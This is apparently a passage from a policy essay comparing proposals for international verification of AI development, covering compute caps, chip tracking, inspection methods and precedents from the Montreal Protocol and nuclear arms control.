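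The AI Futures Project wants a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Under the plan, described in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the United States, China and other powers would let several companies in several countries advance slowly. The companies would be open about "everything but the model weights" so outsiders could check their work.

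The strictest design is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous gains in capability while people kept using existing, safe AI. The agreement would ban research that brings superintelligence closer and cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of what Heron, Alder's invented model, needed. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

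Certification could begin with a few willing countries, and it would make developers more careful without directly limiting their speed. The other two designs would provide far more time for safety research, but neither would achieve much unless both China and the United States joined at the start.

### What could inspectors see?

| Design | What inspectors would check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
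| Certified countries | Whether each national regulator enforces the minimum rules | Military projects, or a developer protected by its own government |
| Verified slowdown | The companies' research, procedures and use of chips | Undeclared data centres and stolen weights |
| Limits on training and research | Where chips go, what large clusters do and what researchers work on | Small clusters and new ideas |

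Chips are the easiest thing to track. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, and those factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would have more trouble finding the millions already sold, some of them through smugglers.

An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would therefore take about five years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations, so exempting it is fairly safe. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would take 29 days. It would draw little more than a megawatt, less than many ordinary factories, so satellites would probably miss it. But a cheat would need nearly 10,000 chips to train another Heron in a year, and that many would be much harder to hide.

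Inspectors of large, declared data centres would need to know what the chips were doing at all times. Alder's 100,000 chips could pass the cap in seven hours, so an annual visit would be useless. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips store occasional fingerprints of the model in training. Inspectors could later repeat a short stretch of the declared training and check whether the results matched. This would reveal much less than handing over the weights, but each government would still worry that the other's recording equipment was a spying device, especially in data centres that also do military work.

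Inspectors cannot count the ideas that make training more efficient. If a researcher finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, the 10²⁴ cap permits a model that used to take 10²⁵ operations. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban such research for this reason, and they acknowledge that better methods could weaken the agreement. They believe it would have been technically sufficient in 2025, though the political will did not exist. Enforcing the research ban would probably mean interviewing scientists and protecting informants. The ban would also stop some work unrelated to superintelligence, since a more efficient training method is just as useful for a medical model.

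### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

The treaty that saved the ozone layer is the best precedent for Trager's trade sanctions. Countries agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut their use of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped exporting to them, so a country that stayed out could not gain by becoming the world's cheap supplier. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund that paid their costs of switching. China joined in 1991, India in 1992, and eventually every country in the United Nations.

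The members also banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They considered banning products made *with* CFCs but not containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them, and concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer cannot tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board. Trager's ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be hard to enforce for the same reason, because an engineer in any country could use Heron to design a car part and an inspector could not tell from the part. A ban on selling chips or buying AI services would be far easier to apply.

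CFCs also had substitutes, so countries could give them up and keep their refrigerators, but there is no comparable substitute for a more capable AI model. Scientists could check compliance with the CFC ban from outside a country by measuring the air, where secret AI training leaves no such trace. In 2018, they reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than it should have. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

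### Nuclear safeguards

Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. These checks are similar to counting chips, and they have been good at showing whether declared material is still where it should be.

The International Atomic Energy Agency was much worse at finding nuclear work that governments had not declared than at checking what they had. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre in the 1980s while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in nearby buildings. The agency learned the programme's scale only after the Gulf War in 1991. Since 1997, countries have been able to accept a stronger protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and take samples of dust, which can reveal traces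 of uranium. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

These safeguards also apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to bind the two leading countries, so the American-Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles is a closer match. Under it, each country stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Rivals that expected to fight each other accepted something like an embedded evaluator. This kind of inspection was possible partly because a missile is large and has to leave by the gate, while a model's weights fit on a few hard drives.

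### The 2026 statements and the Manchester Compact

The diplomacy of 2026 was much less demanding than any of the three designs. In September, 21 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on AI. But the number of signatories is a poor measure of coverage, because nearly all frontier developers are in two countries.

Britain hopes to go further with its proposed Manchester Compact. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked nations to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a sensible choice because China and the United States both belong to it, but it can only issue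 declarations. A text that both countries could sign in 2027 would probably leave out pass marks and inspectors.

The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is not enough if the risks are as large as Amodei says. It wants a United Nations process on verification, with an important role for the countries most exposed to cyber and biological attacks. It also wants a widely accepted body that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. The exposed countries have a strong claim to be heard, since they would suffer from an accident without sharing the profits. But a process open to every government may be too slow, given how fast the technology is developing. Countries with AI institutes could meanwhile develop inspection methods together, as IFP recommends, and offer them to the United Nations later.

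### Would a partial standard help only the careless?

If careful developers accept a standard and reckless ones do not, the reckless ones gain customers and may reach the most dangerous capabilities first. The world would then have lost time without becoming safer. This objection is strong against a long slowdown by American companies alone, because the developers behind them would catch up within months.

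This argument is weaker against safety rules that take little time to follow. Sealing a test environment or reporting an incident takes a developer a few days and costs some money. If a 60-day wait before using a new model for research set Alder back 30 days each time, a 93-day lead would last through about three such waits. The rules would also prevent accidents at the companies with the most capable models, which is worthwhile whatever happens elsewhere.

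Defenders can also use the time before followers catch up. If Heron can find a security hole in June, an open-weight model may find it by December, and Alder can help repair it in between. But as the Firefox test shows, a repair protects only the people who have installed it.

Developers outside the standard may adopt parts of it anyway. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. Reducing the ability itself is the right kind of safeguard for an open-weight model, since Moonshot can't monitor people who run it themselves. But users might be able to restore the ability with further training, and Moonshot tested its own work.

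The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, had ratified it, so no country had to make cuts under it while most of its competitors did nothing. An AI standard could likewise apply its safety rules at once but delay its expensive speed limit until enough developers had joined. Two-thirds of the world's AI computing would be too low a threshold, because the United States could meet it alone.
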